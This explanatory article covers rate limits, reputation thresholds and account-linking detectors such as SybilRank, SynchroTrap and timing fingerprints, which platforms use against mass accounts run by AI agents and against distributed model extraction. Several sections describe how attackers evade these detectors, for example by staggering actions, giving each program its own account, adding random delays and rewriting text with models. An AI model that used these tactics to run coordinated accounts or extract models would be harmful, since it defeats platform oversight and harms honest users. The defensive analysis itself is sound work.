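Each signal takes something different from the attacker, and AI agents reduce some of these costs much more than others.

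| Signal | What 10,000 accounts need | What AI agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One wait, which all the accounts share | Agents keep waiting accounts active, so they look less dormant |
| Effort | 10,000 times the work | The work becomes cheap |
| Money | 10,000 fees | Little, unless each account also earns more |
| Approval of established users | 10,000 times the approvals | Agents write what people approve of, but people have no more time to read it |

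Effort is the trust signal that AI weakens most. Suppose a person paid $3 an hour needs two minutes for a passable Wikipedia edit. Reaching 500 edits takes nearly 17 hours and costs $50. An agent that makes the same edits for a cent each does it for $5. For a thousand accounts, the attacker's bill falls from $50,000 to $5,000, and they no longer have to recruit and manage people for more than 16,000 hours of work. These prices are invented, but AI clearly makes the edits cheaper, and the cost of running models keeps falling.

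Votes are somewhat harder to get, though agents can win them too. In a covert experiment that became public in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than a thousand comments for r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Ordinary users, voting in good faith, had given the accounts about 10,000 karma before the researchers told the moderators. That is enough for ten accounts to meet a 1,000-karma minimum.

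AI cannot increase the number of approvals that real people give. If established members give V approvals a day and a new account needs k of them, at most V/k accounts can qualify each day. With 5,000 approvals a day and a threshold of 50, that is 100 accounts. An attacker who wanted 1,000 accounts within a month would need 50,000 of the community's 150,000 approvals, and somebody would probably notice a third of all approvals going to unfamiliar accounts. The same limit applies to honest newcomers, who would have to compete with the attacker's accounts for approvals.

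The ceiling holds only while the voters are real. Once an attacker controls enough accounts that can vote, V grows with every account added. It also helps if approval takes some thought. An upvote takes a second, and people give it to anything that reads well. Wikipedia grants its more sensitive permissions only on request, after a person has reviewed the applicant. If each request takes ten minutes, a thousand would take one volunteer about 21 eight-hour days. Few volunteers have that time, so agents could still do harm by flooding the queue until reviewers start approving at a glance. Using a language model to review requests removes the bottleneck for attackers as well as for honest applicants.

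An agent that has to make 500 good edits to gain trust gives Wikipedia 500 good edits, and for many small permissions that is enough to justify the requirement. But if the permission is worth more to an attacker than the work of earning it, the attacker can make the good edits just to abuse the permission once. As agents improve, that work takes less effort and more abuse becomes worthwhile. A platform that relies on effort then has to raise its thresholds, which hurts slow human contributors most, or reduce what the permissions allow.

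### Losing trust

Users can lose reputation points on Stack Overflow as well as earn them. On Stack Internal, the parent company's service for private sites, users who drop below the threshold for a permission lose it immediately, according to the help page *Reputation and voting*. When a site on the public network leaves its trial phase, its thresholds rise, and users who no longer qualify for a permission lose it.

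If rebuilding a record costs C and the platform catches abuse with probability p, the threat of losing the record deters only abuse worth less than p × C. With C at $50 and an even chance of getting caught, the threat deters abuse worth less than $25. If AI reduces C to $5, that limit falls to $2.50. Better detection can at most double either figure, because p cannot exceed 1, so a platform facing cheap agents must make trust harder to rebuild, for example by requiring a returning member to get approval from a person, as Wikipedia's arbitrators did.

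Reputation can also decay over time. Suppose an active member earns 50 points a month and every account loses 5% of its total each month. The member's score levels off at 1,000, where the monthly loss equals the gain. If the owner then stops using the account, the score falls below 500 after about 14 months, and any permission that needs 500 points lapses. Decay helps against people who buy or take over abandoned accounts, and against revived accounts like those Two Six Technologies found in influence campaigns on X. It also penalises honest members who take a year off to look after a baby, and it puts less pressure on agents, which can keep an account busy with little effort, than on human-run farms.

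### Carrying trust from place to place

Someone with a good record in one community will probably behave well in another, and making them start from nothing wastes their time. But if communities accept reputation earned elsewhere, an attacker can farm it wherever that is easiest. If 20 Reddit communities each require 1,000 karma, an account that earns 1,000 anywhere can enter them all, whereas it would need 20,000 in total if each community counted only karma earned there.

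A Stack Exchange user who reaches 200 points on one site gets a bonus of 100 on every other site. That is enough to upvote and comment, but not to downvote, which takes 125. When a question attracts many poor answers, the site may "protect" it, and users then need ten points earned on that site to answer it. The bonus therefore frees proven members from the restrictions on beginners without giving them any real power.

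Reddit gives moderators a Reputation Filter, which looks for signs of spam across the whole site, and Crowd Control, which hides or holds back posts from people the community doesn't yet trust. The company recommends Crowd Control for sudden surges of visitors, many of whom may have good records elsewhere.

Codidact, a question-and-answer platform, goes further and ties each ability to success in the matching activity, so that good answers don't earn the right to edit tags. It uses a modified Wilson score, a statistical way to avoid reading too much into a short record. In the standard version, a user with n successes and no failures gets a cautious estimate of their true success rate of

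n / (n + 3.84).

Five successes out of five give a score of 57%, twenty out of twenty give 84%, and reaching 95% takes 73 out of 73. An attacker can no longer build up trust through the easiest activity and use it elsewhere, but everyone needs a great deal of activity to qualify. Codidact at one point required 76 approved edits for the ability to edit tags, and 196 helpful flags at a 99% success rate for another ability. A discussion on Codidact's own site described these thresholds as tough to achieve in quiet communities and proposed making the abilities easier to earn.

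### Publishing the thresholds

Stack Overflow's *Membership has its privileges* (2010) announced pages that list every permission and show the user's progress towards each as a percentage. Until then, according to the post, users gained new powers overnight without explanation. Publishing these requirements gives newcomers a reason to contribute and lets them see why the site has refused them something.

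Many Reddit communities don't publish their minimums for karma and account age. The moderators of r/unpopularopinion hid their filter rules from trolls, which also confused honest members. Secrecy can stop an impatient attacker with one account, but an attacker with hundreds can work out the minimums by seeing which accounts get through. A newcomer whose only post disappears without explanation will take much longer to work them out. Because these minimums are so simple, hiding them probably hurts honest users more than it hurts attackers.

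Platforms have a stronger case for keeping secret the signals they use to detect abuse, such as which votes they ignore or what makes an account look automated. Attackers who know these signals can change their behaviour at once, and honest users rarely need to know them. Hacker News keeps its ranking algorithm private for this reason. Community Notes publishes its scoring, which lets outsiders check a system that decides whose corrections millions of people see, even though manipulators can read it too.

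Publishing a threshold can even help with detection. Wikipedia's threshold of 500 edits and 30 days is public, so an editor who needs access quickly knows what to aim for. Accounts that reach it on the first possible day are almost three times as likely as others to be blocked.

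## Setting rate limits and caps

Rate limits cap how much an account may do of what the age and reputation rules allow. To set a limit, a platform has to choose what to count, how to count it and whom to count it against.

### The token bucket

One common method is the *token bucket*. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds at most b tokens, and the platform adds r tokens a second until the bucket is full. Every action uses up one token. When the bucket is empty, the platform refuses the next action or makes it wait. (These tokens are permissions to act, and have nothing to do with the fragments of text that AI companies also call tokens.)

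Suppose a bucket holds up to 60 tokens (b) and gains 1 per second (r). An account that has been inactive for a while has a full bucket and can take 60 actions at once. After that it can take one action a second, and if it stops for a minute the bucket fills up again. The platform can store the number of tokens left and the time of the last action, then calculate the current number when the account next acts, so it doesn't need to add a token every second. An account left with 5 tokens after its last action ten seconds ago has 15 now.

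An account can spend only the tokens it started with, which is at most b, and those that have arrived since. In t seconds it can therefore act at most

b + r × t

times. In this example that is 60 + 3,600 = 3,660 actions in an hour. A thousand accounts have a thousand buckets, and together they can act 3.66 million times.

The bucket's size (b) allows for legitimate bursts, such as someone opening twenty pages at once, while the refill rate (r) controls the long-run total. A full burst adds less than 2% to an account's total over an hour, but a thousand accounts can spend their full buckets in the same second and deliver 60,000 actions. A platform should therefore reduce b if it is worried about sudden pile-ons, and r if it is worried about somebody slowly copying its data.

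A *fixed window* is simpler. The platform counts each account's actions and resets the count to zero at the start of every clock hour. But with a limit of 3,600 an hour, an account can act 3,600 times at 11:59 and another 3,600 times at 12:00. A *sliding window* prevents this by counting the previous sixty minutes, but the platform has to store the time of every recent action. The token bucket gives almost the same protection with only two stored numbers.

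### What to count

A limit works best when it counts whatever causes the harm or the expense. Amazon's Simple Email Service (SES), which sends email for other businesses, counts recipients rather than messages, according to Amazon's *Service quotas in Amazon SES*. If it counted messages, a spammer who could address 50 people in each one could reach 10,000 people with an allowance of 200.

The number of requests is a poor measure of AI model use, because one request may ask for a single sentence and another for a summary of a whole book. Model providers therefore also count the text going in and out, and their usage tiers limit both requests and text. A spending limit reduces the loss from a stolen card but is less effective against misuse, because halving prices doubles the number of answers an attacker can get for the same money.

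A *cap on open items* limits how many unresolved submissions an account can have, and it suits work that somebody has to review. If an account may have k items open and a review takes w days, the account can submit k/w items a day on average. With three open items and six-day reviews, that is one item every two days. If a flood of submissions stretches reviews to 30 days, the same cap allows only one every ten days. This slows honest contributors too. Some code projects cap open pull requests in this way. arXiv, the online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, has allowed each submitter at most three active submissions since 2024, according to theHigherGeometer (2026).

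### Whom to count against

With a limit on each account, the total activity allowed grows with the number of accounts, so platforms also set limits on things that are harder to multiply, such as payment cards. If a thousand accounts pay with ten cards, applying the same limit to each card reduces the total allowed from 3.66 million actions an hour to 36,600.

A limit per network address restricts one machine running many accounts. But universities and mobile operators put thousands of people behind a few addresses, and attackers can rent addresses in bulk. A limit per organisation stops its members from multiplying their allowance, although one careless member can then use up everyone's. Platforms often apply several limits, and an action has to pass all of them.

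Small choices about what a limit applies to can matter a good deal. AWS sets email quotas separately for each geographical region, so a customer who uses three regions has three quotas. A customer whom AWS has approved in one region still starts under the tightest limits in the next, which stops people from exploiting the separate quotas, perhaps by design.

Extra accounts don't help an attacker get around a limit on what each target can receive. Suppose a messaging service delivers at most 20 messages a day from strangers to any one inbox. An attacker can get no more than 20 through, however many accounts they use. This only works if the limit covers all senders together. New customers of AWS's voice service can each send any one person at most five voice messages a day, so a thousand new customers could still send the same person 5,000.

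A daily cap on messages from strangers stops an attacker from flooding an inbox, but the attacker can use the cap to crowd out honest senders. Suppose five honest strangers write to the inbox each day, an attacker sends 995 messages, and the service delivers 20 of the 1,000, chosen at random. On average, one honest message gets through every ten days. Limits on password guessing have the same weakness. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out.

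The usual remedy is to reserve part of the allowance. If the service keeps 15 of the 20 places for senders with a good record, an attacker with new accounts can compete only for the other five. Strangers with a good record can still get through, but newcomers mostly can't, and the attacker has a reason to build up good records on its own accounts.

Something similar can happen by accident when many users share one system. In June 2026, a surge of new traffic hit the interface programs use to fetch data from arXiv. According to Maltzan's *Rate limit issue*, the interface slowed down and at times refused requests too quickly. arXiv restored normal service by limiting the new traffic.

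### Limits that rise with a record

Email providers have long raised limits gradually, because anyone can set up a new sending address. Providers such as Gmail judge incoming mail partly by the past behaviour of the sender's network address and domain. A new sender has no past, so providers are likely to delay a large first mailing or put it in the spam folder. Honest businesses therefore *warm up* a new address by starting with small batches to people who are likely to open them, then sending more each week as long as few recipients complain.

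A sender who starts at 200 messages a day and doubles the number every three days reaches 51,200 a day after 24 days. By then the providers have a record of about 153,000 messages, almost three times the next day's volume. This limits what a sender can gain by behaving well for a while and then turning to spam.

Spammers can warm up addresses too. Some firms sell warm-up as a service, using a pool of mailboxes that automatically send, open and answer one another's messages. The resulting engagement comes only from within the pool, so it is not evidence that other recipients want the sender's mail.

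SES applies a stricter version to new customers. AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)* explains that every new account starts in a *sandbox*, where it can send one message a second and 200 a day. More importantly, it can send only to a simulator or to addresses the customer has already verified. A thousand sandboxed accounts could send 200,000 messages a day, but not to strangers, so a spammer would gain nothing by opening more accounts.

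To leave the sandbox, a customer gives AWS a website address, describes the mail they plan to send and promises to write only to people who have asked for it. AWS usually answers within 24 hours. A language model could easily produce a plausible website and description, but AWS still reviews each application, so an attacker cannot leave the sandbox simply by waiting.

EmailDelivery.com, a mailing company, says in *Getting approved for Amazon SES production access* that an approved customer starts at 50,000 messages a day and 14 a second. The daily limit is 250 times the sandbox's, and a fraudulent customer who passed the review could use it all in an hour. This approach depends far more on a single decision than warming up does.

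After that, the limits rise with good conduct. AWS's *Increasing your Amazon SES sending quotas* says that the company may automatically raise them for customers who send mail that people want, get few complaints, rarely write to addresses that don't exist and regularly send close to their current quota. The last condition stops customers from building up large quotas on idle accounts, which could make those accounts valuable to anyone who bought or stole them.

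### Making unknown senders retry

*Greylisting* delays unfamiliar email instead of limiting its volume. The programmer Evan Harris proposed it in 2003, when much spam came from crude programs that tried each address only once. When a greylisting server receives a message with an unfamiliar combination of network address, sender and recipient, it returns a temporary error. A properly run sending server keeps the message and tries again later, as the email standard requires. The receiving server accepts the second attempt if enough time has passed, and records the combination so that later messages arrive without delay.

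Greylisting worked at first because an honest server can retry with almost no effort, while early spam programs would have had to keep a list of failed messages and resend them. Some spammers then added this feature, and others sent their mail through hacked accounts at ordinary email companies, whose servers retry automatically. Like an age requirement, greylisting now does little more than make attackers wait.

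Greylisting still has some value because other servers may report the sender and add its address to a shared blocklist during the delay. But it also delays legitimate mail, which is annoying when someone is waiting for a login code. Large companies may also retry from a different network address, so the receiving server treats the second attempt as a first attempt.

### arXiv's two papers a month

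arXiv relied for years on the fact that writing a paper takes time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how many papers anyone could write, and that volunteer moderators restricted the few people who went far above it. AI has removed that limit. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

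The physicist Contaldi (2026) reports that in under four hours an AI agent collected and analysed the data for his study of arXiv submissions and wrote the first draft. He estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

Since October 1, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Rejected papers count towards the limit, which makes sense because moderators have to read them too. An older cap of three active submissions also limits bursts around the end of the month. Someone who submits two papers on October 31 could otherwise submit two more on November 1, but if the first two are still under review, they can add only one.

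October nevertheless brought a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, which also had 22 weekdays. Submissions were growing so quickly that there might have been more without the cap, but it didn't reverse the trend.

A cap per person limits the heaviest submitters but not growth in the number of people submitting. Suppose 90 people submit one paper each, eight submit two and two submit ten, for a total of 126 papers. A cap of two stops 16 of them, or 13%, by restricting two people. If the number of people then doubles in the same proportions, the number of papers also doubles, even with the cap.

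arXiv's growth is mostly of this second kind, at least in mathematics, where it has been fastest. Contaldi compared September 2025 with September 2026 and found that mathematics papers had increased from 3,945 to 8,203. Two-thirds of the growth came from a larger number of authors. Higher output per author accounted for 18%, and smaller teams for the rest. The number of authors with more than five papers in the month did rise sharply, from three to 53, but that is still 53 people out of 13,536.

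Contaldi also calculated an upper bound on the share of papers the cap could affect. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had at least one author who appeared on three or more that month, and the cap could not have affected the rest. The real effect must be much smaller, because someone with three papers can still submit two, co-authors may have submitted some of them, and his count treats two people with the same name as one author.

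Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted papers over a longer period, from January to August 2026. They found that 3.8% of mathematics authors had five or more papers and 0.49% had ten or more. Ten papers in eight months is an average of 1.25 a month. The cap would affect these authors only when they had several papers ready at once, and they could usually submit the extra ones a month later.

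Teams can also avoid the limit by taking turns, because it applies to whoever submits the paper, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Five co-authors can submit ten papers a month between them, while a sole author can submit two. A dishonest author might open a second account, but that has become harder. Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough (Gault, 2026).

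The total number of papers may be the wrong measure of success, though. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If so, restricting a few people could save moderators a lot of work even while submissions rise. arXiv could check whether it has by tracking the number of support tickets and how long papers wait for moderation.

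Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv based its cap on how much time its volunteers have, not how much science people are doing. She argues that an honest researcher with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. She is right about how arXiv set the cap, but somebody has to check the papers, and the alternative for now is a longer queue for everyone. Her argument is stronger against giving everyone the same cap. arXiv could let people submit more once moderators had accepted several of their papers, as AWS raises limits for senders who get few complaints.

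arXiv already uses something like this for authors it has suspended over obvious, unchecked AI text, such as references to papers that don't exist. According to CERN Courier, some of them have to submit peer-reviewed work when they return, and arXiv typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

### Signs that a limit is wrong

A platform can often tell from its own records that it has set a limit badly. One sign is a cluster of accounts just below the threshold. Suppose the limit is 50 actions a day, and about 400 accounts make between 38 and 43. If 1,500 accounts make between 44 and 49, the extra 1,100 or so need explaining. Some may belong to operators who have worked out the limit and set their software to stay under it, much as sockpuppets on Wikipedia make their 500th edit as soon as their accounts are 30 days old.

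Honest users also cluster just below a limit, especially if the platform encourages it, as AWS does by requiring customers to send close to their quota before they can get a higher one. Refused requests can help distinguish these users from automated accounts. If the limit is 50 actions a day, an ordinary user who needs more will usually reach it, see an error and perhaps try again. An account that makes 49 actions every day for a month without an error looks more like a program configured to stay under the limit. This pattern is a reason to look more closely, but it isn't proof, because careful developers of legitimate software also build in the limits they have read about.

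If many established accounts reach a limit, it is probably too low. A research institute's staff may reach one without knowing it. Montgomery (2026), writing from the Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Canada, asked arXiv to raise its threshold because throttling had suspended the tool that collects the institute's papers.

Before introducing a limit, a platform should record what its established users do on their busiest days, because afterwards nobody can exceed the limit and the figures no longer show how much people wanted to do. With a million active accounts, a limit that 99% of users never reach would still affect 10,000 people. Once the limit is in place, the platform can count refusals and check a sample of the refused accounts to see whether it is mostly stopping legitimate users.

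The third sign is a rising total of requests from many accounts that each make only a few. If the limit is 50 requests a day per account, an attacker with 10,000 accounts can make 50,000 requests a day by sending five from each. Halving the limit wouldn't affect this attacker. Cutting it below five would, but would also make the service useless to most honest customers.

Legitimate use can produce the same figures. Mathematics submissions to arXiv doubled mainly because thousands more people each sent a paper or two. To distinguish many separate users from one person with 10,000 accounts, a platform has to look for features the accounts share, such as payment cards, network addresses or hours of activity.

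## Recognising many accounts run by one actor

A limit on each account does little against someone with a thousand accounts unless the platform knows that one actor runs them all. *Account linking* means inferring that one actor runs several accounts. Platforms have to examine groups of accounts because any single fake account may look legitimate, with a believable name and profile, as *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out.

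### What the accounts share

Operators of many accounts reuse resources such as payment cards and devices because replacing them takes money or time. One payment card may fund fifty accounts. A browser reveals its version, language, screen size and stored cookies, which together can identify a device shared by several accounts. The accounts may also connect from the same network address, sign up minutes apart under similar names, or act at the same time because one program controls them all.

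Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns to three laboratories by combining network addresses, technical data attached to requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. One laboratory spread its work over several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise.

How strongly a match suggests a common operator depends on how often honest accounts match too. In an invented population, one pair of accounts in 10,000 has a common operator. Of those pairs, 90% share a network address, compared with 1% of honest pairs. A shared address raises the chance of a common operator from 0.01% to only about 0.9%. If half of the pairs with a common operator also share a payment card, compared with one honest pair in 10,000, finding both matches raises the chance to about 98%. But this calculation assumes that the two matches are independent among honest pairs,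 and often they aren't, because two colleagues may share both an office network and a company card.

### SybilRank: following friendships

In the early 2010s Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, had 14 full-time employees looking for fake accounts, mostly by checking accounts that users had reported. Only about 5% of those were fake. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) proposed a better way to choose which accounts to check. Its method, SybilRank, assumes that fake accounts can befriend one another freely but make few friends among real people.

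Staff first confirm by hand that a few accounts are real. These become *seeds*, and SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust equally among them. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its friends in equal shares and receives theirs:

an account's new trust = the sum, over its friends, of (friend's trust ÷ friend's number of friends).

SybilRank stops after roughly log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts. It then ranks accounts by their trust divided by their number of friends, so that popular accounts don't rank highly just for being popular.

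The process has to stop early. In one example, a single friendship links a group of five real accounts to a group of four fakes, and two of the real accounts start with 648 units of trust between them. After four rounds, the fakes hold 98 units in total. The best-placed fake has 18 units per friend, while every real account has at least 30. If the process continues for more than 50 rounds, every account ends up with 27 units per friend, so the ranking can no longer separate real accounts from fakes.

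An attacker gains little by adding more fake accounts, because trust can reach them only through friendships with real people. Cao and colleagues proved that, if those friendships form at random in a well-connected network of n accounts, the number of fakes that outrank real users grows at most in proportion to the number of those friendships times log n.

Researchers tested SybilRank on a 2011 snapshot of Tuenti's 11 million accounts. They checked about 100 potential seeds, spread across the network's large communities so that real users would not look isolated merely because their community had no seeds. They then inspected samples of 100 accounts from each block of 50,000, starting at the bottom of the ranking. Every sampled account in the lowest block was fake, as were about 90% across the lowest 200,000. Higher up, the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%. Checking those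 200,000 accounts would take about 570 hours of work, compared with 10,300 hours to find as many fakes through user reports. Tuenti kept its total number of fakes confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share SybilRank missed.

Cao and colleagues recommended using the ranking to choose accounts for human review or for a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. They did not recommend automatic bans. Genuine newcomers have few friends and would rank low, so the researchers left very recent accounts out of the ranking. This also gives an attacker time to finish using a disposable account before it is ranked.

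*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes Facebook's SybilEdge, which addresses this gap by looking at a new account's first few friend requests and how people respond to them. Another successor, Íntegro, predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. Íntegro's designers argued that fakes could gain many real friends through simple social engineering, which breaks SybilRank's main assumption.

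### SynchroTrap: acting together

Facebook once caught 450 accounts uploading spam photos for diet pills. Over a week, they had uploaded in bursts from a few network addresses, while 450 randomly chosen accounts had uploaded at scattered times from many addresses. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014), Cao, Yang and colleagues explain the spam accounts' pattern by the attackers' economics. They say attackers pay for machines by the hour, and their customers want a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline.

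Their system, SynchroTrap, records three things about each action: the account, the time, and either the network address it came from or its target, such as a page to like. Two actions match if they share that address or target and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. The similarity of two accounts over a week is

matching actions ÷ (A's actions + B's actions − matching actions).

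If account A logs in 40 times from an address, account B logs in 50 times from the same address, and 36 of these logins match, their similarity is 36/54, or 67%. SynchroTrap links pairs of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats every connected set of accounts as one group. Two dissimilar accounts can therefore end up in the same group if a third resembles both. Facebook kept only large groups, because its security team had found that almost every account in groups of more than 200 was malicious.

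In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff checked samples and confirmed at least 99% as malicious. Facebook's other systems had missed 76% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught giving fake likes to pages, and 98% of those it caught through their logins.

An attacker can avoid detection by spreading actions out over time. If two accounts each log in ten times from one address at random times during a week, they will match about once, for a similarity of around 6%. Spreading actions out slows the attacker down, which matters to someone who has promised 10,000 likes by the next day. Cao and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how many accounts could use one address or target undetected, but with one-hour windows over a week the limit is a number 50 digits long, too large to constrain an attacker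 in practice.

### When AI runs the accounts

Both methods rely on operators taking shortcuts, and AI makes several of these unnecessary. An agent can befriend strangers through conversation, which weakens SybilRank. It can also give each account its own schedule and style. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), coordinated accounts already adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of the communities they enter. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes detection based on grammar mistakes or simple repetition as obsolete.

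High scores on older data are weak evidence that a detector will catch accounts run by language models. *Adaptive Causal Coordination Detection for Social Media* (Ding and Han, 2026) reports an F1 score of 87.3%. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found. But one of the paper's main test sets comes from Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose employees ran fake Twitter accounts before modern language models existed. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a simulation in which detectors trained on traditional data lost accuracy against accounts run by language models.

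Accounts run by one actor still show some signs of coordination when their wording varies, because they share a purpose. For example, a thousand accounts might all promote the same page. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

Many operators of AI accounts also don't try to hide. On a platform for AI agents, *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classified 115,232 of 174,458 accounts as puppets. Of these, 98,504 had posted several times within seconds and 80,960 had posted near-copies. Only 27 were in groups of more than ten accounts that posted to the same thread within five seconds. The researchers confirmed 94% of a sample of 200, which implies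 that about 6,900 accounts were wrongly flagged. Rapid posting shows only that a program runs an account, not whether the same person runs another.

### Linking customers of a model API

SybilRank cannot be applied to customers of a model API, the interface through which programs use a model, because they have no friends lists. A provider could instead build a network of accounts linked by shared cards and addresses, but those links would be grounds for suspicion.

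Even when attackers have removed all other links between their accounts, the provider still sees the text of every request. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how well that text can be used to detect a campaign. The study planted campaigns of 50 accounts in a public log of real chats. A detector summarised the topics of each account's requests, compared them with the previous four weeks, and looked for accounts whose topics had shifted from the usual mix in the same direction. In 86–100% of weeks, it caught campaigns that sent questions from standard training datasets. The range fell to 50–96% when the planted accounts mixed in ordinary requests.

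However, those 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts under observation. Among 100,000 customers they would be 0.05%, and Khilar found no reliable detector once the share fell to 2.5% or below. The detector also cannot tell copying from testing, and honest groups that ran a standard mathematics test from a few accounts set off an earlier version in about 80% of weeks. Request text is more useful for finding the rest of a known group of accounts than for finding the group in the first place. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts and the campaign's size, the method recovered at least 96% of them.

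Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, ignored the text and used only the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. If eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request from another account, at most eight accounts are busy at once, and as one goes quiet another starts. The number of busy accounts varies much more when 40 independent customers use them.

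Khilar measures this as

R = variance of the number of busy accounts ÷ the sum of each account's own variance.

R is about 1 when accounts are independent. It is about 0.2 when eight programs, each busy 80% of the time, pick at random among the 40 accounts. A low R reveals accounts that take turns, whereas SynchroTrap looks for accounts that act together.

Given a fifth of the accounts in a planted campaign, one method ranked the rest against up to 3,069 real accounts on a commercial AI service. For four common ways of dividing requests among accounts, it ranked a campaign account above a randomly chosen outside account at least 94% of the time. Random waits of up to 30 seconds did not hide programs that used the accounts in a fixed order.

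An attacker can avoid having accounts linked by giving each program its own account, which makes the traffic look like honest automated work. How much this slows the attacker depends on the rate limit. At 15 requests a minute per account, the attacker lost almost no speed. At three requests a minute, with only eight programs available, the best evasion kept 55–61% of the original speed. Tight limits on each account therefore encourage attackers to rotate among accounts, which makes the accounts easier to link. An attacker who can run a separate program for every account loses much less speed.

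### Honest people behind one signal

Every linking signal also connects people who have nothing to do with an attack:

| Signal | How attackers avoid sharing it | Honest people who share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Buy or steal more cards | Families, colleagues, a reseller's customers |
| Device | Use more machines, or software that imitates them | People using a library computer |
| Network address | Rent more addresses | Students, office staff, mobile and VPN customers |
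| Registration pattern | Stagger sign-ups and vary names | A class that joins together |
| Timing | Slow down and vary the intervals | Viewers of a live match |
| Wording | Have a model rewrite it for almost nothing | People who use the same template or AI tool |

Wording is the easiest signal for an actor to vary, and payment details are among the hardest. If a provider accepts five accounts per card, an actor needs 2,000 working cards to run 10,000 accounts. Network addresses are easier to obtain than they seem. The two million accounts in SynchroTrap's study used about 1.2 million addresses, partly because many were hijacked accounts of real people.

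It is also easiest to link accounts wrongly by IP address, because VPNs (services that relay their users' traffic), universities and mobile operators put many people behind one address. In 2013, most addresses had fewer than 100 people a day logging in to Facebook, but a few had more than 100,000. If an attacker runs 50 of the 100,000 accounts behind an address, a random account there has a 0.05% chance of being the attacker's. If there are only 60 accounts behind the address, the chance is 83%.

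Resellers and companies also cause false alarms when accounts are linked by payment or timing. A company that spreads one queue of work over several accounts looks exactly like a campaign in Khilar's timing tests. If honest arrangements of this kind outnumber campaigns ten to one, only about 9% of alarms come from campaigns. In the commercial service's records, Khilar found 46 accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. Random sharing would have produced a much wider spread, so one program was almost certainly assigning the requests in turn, but Khilar could not tell who ran it or whether it broke any rule.

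When a platform joins linked pairs of accounts into groups, even rare false links can cause large errors. Among a million honest accounts, a one-in-a-million chance of a false link between any two gives each account one false link on average. Above that rate, unrelated accounts start to merge into one enormous group, even though almost every individual comparison was correct. SynchroTrap helps keep false links rare by matching accounts over a whole week.

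A platform can correctly link accounts to one actor and still punish the wrong person, because banning a hijacked account hurts its owner as well as the attacker. When Facebook's staff reviewed accounts that SynchroTrap had caught installing malicious apps, they classed 64% as taken over through malware or deception and 29% as fakes. The percentages are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so the sample may have been very small. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) found that confusing abusive accounts with hijacked ones was the most common error of every method it tested on advertisers.

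Even a low error rate affects many people when a provider bans accounts in large numbers. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for all kinds of violations (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). If 1% of those bans were mistaken, 14,500 accounts would have been banned by mistake.

### Acting on an uncertain link

A platform can respond according to how sure it is that an account belongs to a campaign. In one of Khilar's tests, the method ranked accounts by how well they fitted a campaign, and 72% of the top-ranked accounts belonged to it. Banning 40 such accounts would cut off about 11 innocent customers, whereas sending them to a reviewer would take some staff time.

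A shared limit on linked accounts is a useful compromise because honest people rarely use their full allowance. Suppose a platform allows each account 50 actions a day and links 40 accounts that share a university IP address. If the accounts belong to students who each take about five actions a day, the group needs 200. A shared limit of 400 would hardly affect them, but it would cut an attacker with 40 accounts from 2,000 actions a day to 400. The platform should still reserve a few actions for each account so that an attacker among the students can't use up the whole limit, and it can exempt accounts with long, good records.

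Other responses undo the benefit of having many accounts. A site can count the votes of linked accounts as one vote. Facebook cancelled a group's fake likes and follows only when every account in the group had taken the same action, so that owners of hijacked accounts would keep their genuine ones. It also made suspicious accounts solve a CAPTCHA or confirm a phone number. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts were caught again, some because the attacker or the owner had passed the check. Capable AI now makes CAPTCHAs a weaker check, but requiring a separate phone number for each account still costs the attacker something.

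A provider can also test whether the same program is driving two accounts. For each request from a suspected account, it secretly chooses at random whether to delay the end of the answer by 0.15 seconds. If requests from another account also tend to arrive later when there is a delay, the same program is probably driving both. Khilar linked planted accounts in this way with little effect on other users, although random waits of two seconds were enough to hide the connection. A positive result shows only that the accounts share a program, so a provider also needs evidence of misuse before it bans them.

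### The privacy cost

A platform has to collect evidence about all its accounts to find the few that one actor runs. SynchroTrap processed terabytes of activity data a day, nearly all of it about people who had done nothing wrong. The same evidence can link accounts that someone keeps separate for good reasons, such as one for discussing an illness and another, under a different name, for work.

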